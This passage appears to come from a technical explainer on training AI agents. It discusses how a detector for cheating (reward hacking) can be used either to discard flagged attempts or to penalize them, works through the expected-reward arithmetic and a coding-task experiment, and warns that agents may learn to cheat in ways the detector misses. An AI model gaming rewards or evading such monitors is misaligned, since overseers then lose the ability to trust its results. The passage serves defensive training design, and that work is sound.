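SMITH also counts a hidden question as solved only if the evaluator made a successful call to the tool. Without this rule, a useless tool could earn reward whenever the evaluator could answer the question on its own.

### Penalizing or discarding flagged attempts

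Developers can also use a detector, such as a second judge that looks for cheating, and either discard the attempts it flags or reduce their reward. Suppose undetected cheating always earns a reward of 1, while honest attempts succeed 30 percent of the time. The detector flags 90 percent of cheating attempts and 10 percent of honest ones.

If developers discard every flagged attempt, a tenth of the cheating attempts remain, each with a reward of 1. Honest attempts average 0.30, so training still pushes the agent toward cheating, but more slowly. If developers instead set the reward of flagged attempts to zero, cheating averages 0.10 and honest work averages 0.27, so training favors honest work.

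Setting the reward for flagged attempts to zero isn't enough to deter cheating on hard questions. If honest attempts succeed only 5 percent of the time, their average reward is 0.045, compared with 0.10 for cheating. A reward of −1 for flagged attempts would fix this by lowering the average to −0.80 for cheating and about −0.06 for honest work. However, each false alarm would then reduce the reward by more, and GRPO spreads the penalty over the whole attempt.

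Experiments on programming tasks with a deliberate loophole show the same tradeoff. Penalizing attempts flagged as cheating suppressed cheating better than discarding them, but inaccurate detectors harmed the model's programming ability more when used for penalties than for discarding. However, discarding leaves fewer attempts to learn from and gives any undetected cheating more influence on the update.

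A detector is also a judge that the agent can learn to exploit. The number of flagged attempts can fall because the agent has stopped cheating or because it now cheats in ways that the detector misses. Human audits therefore need to include attempts that the detector didn't flag.
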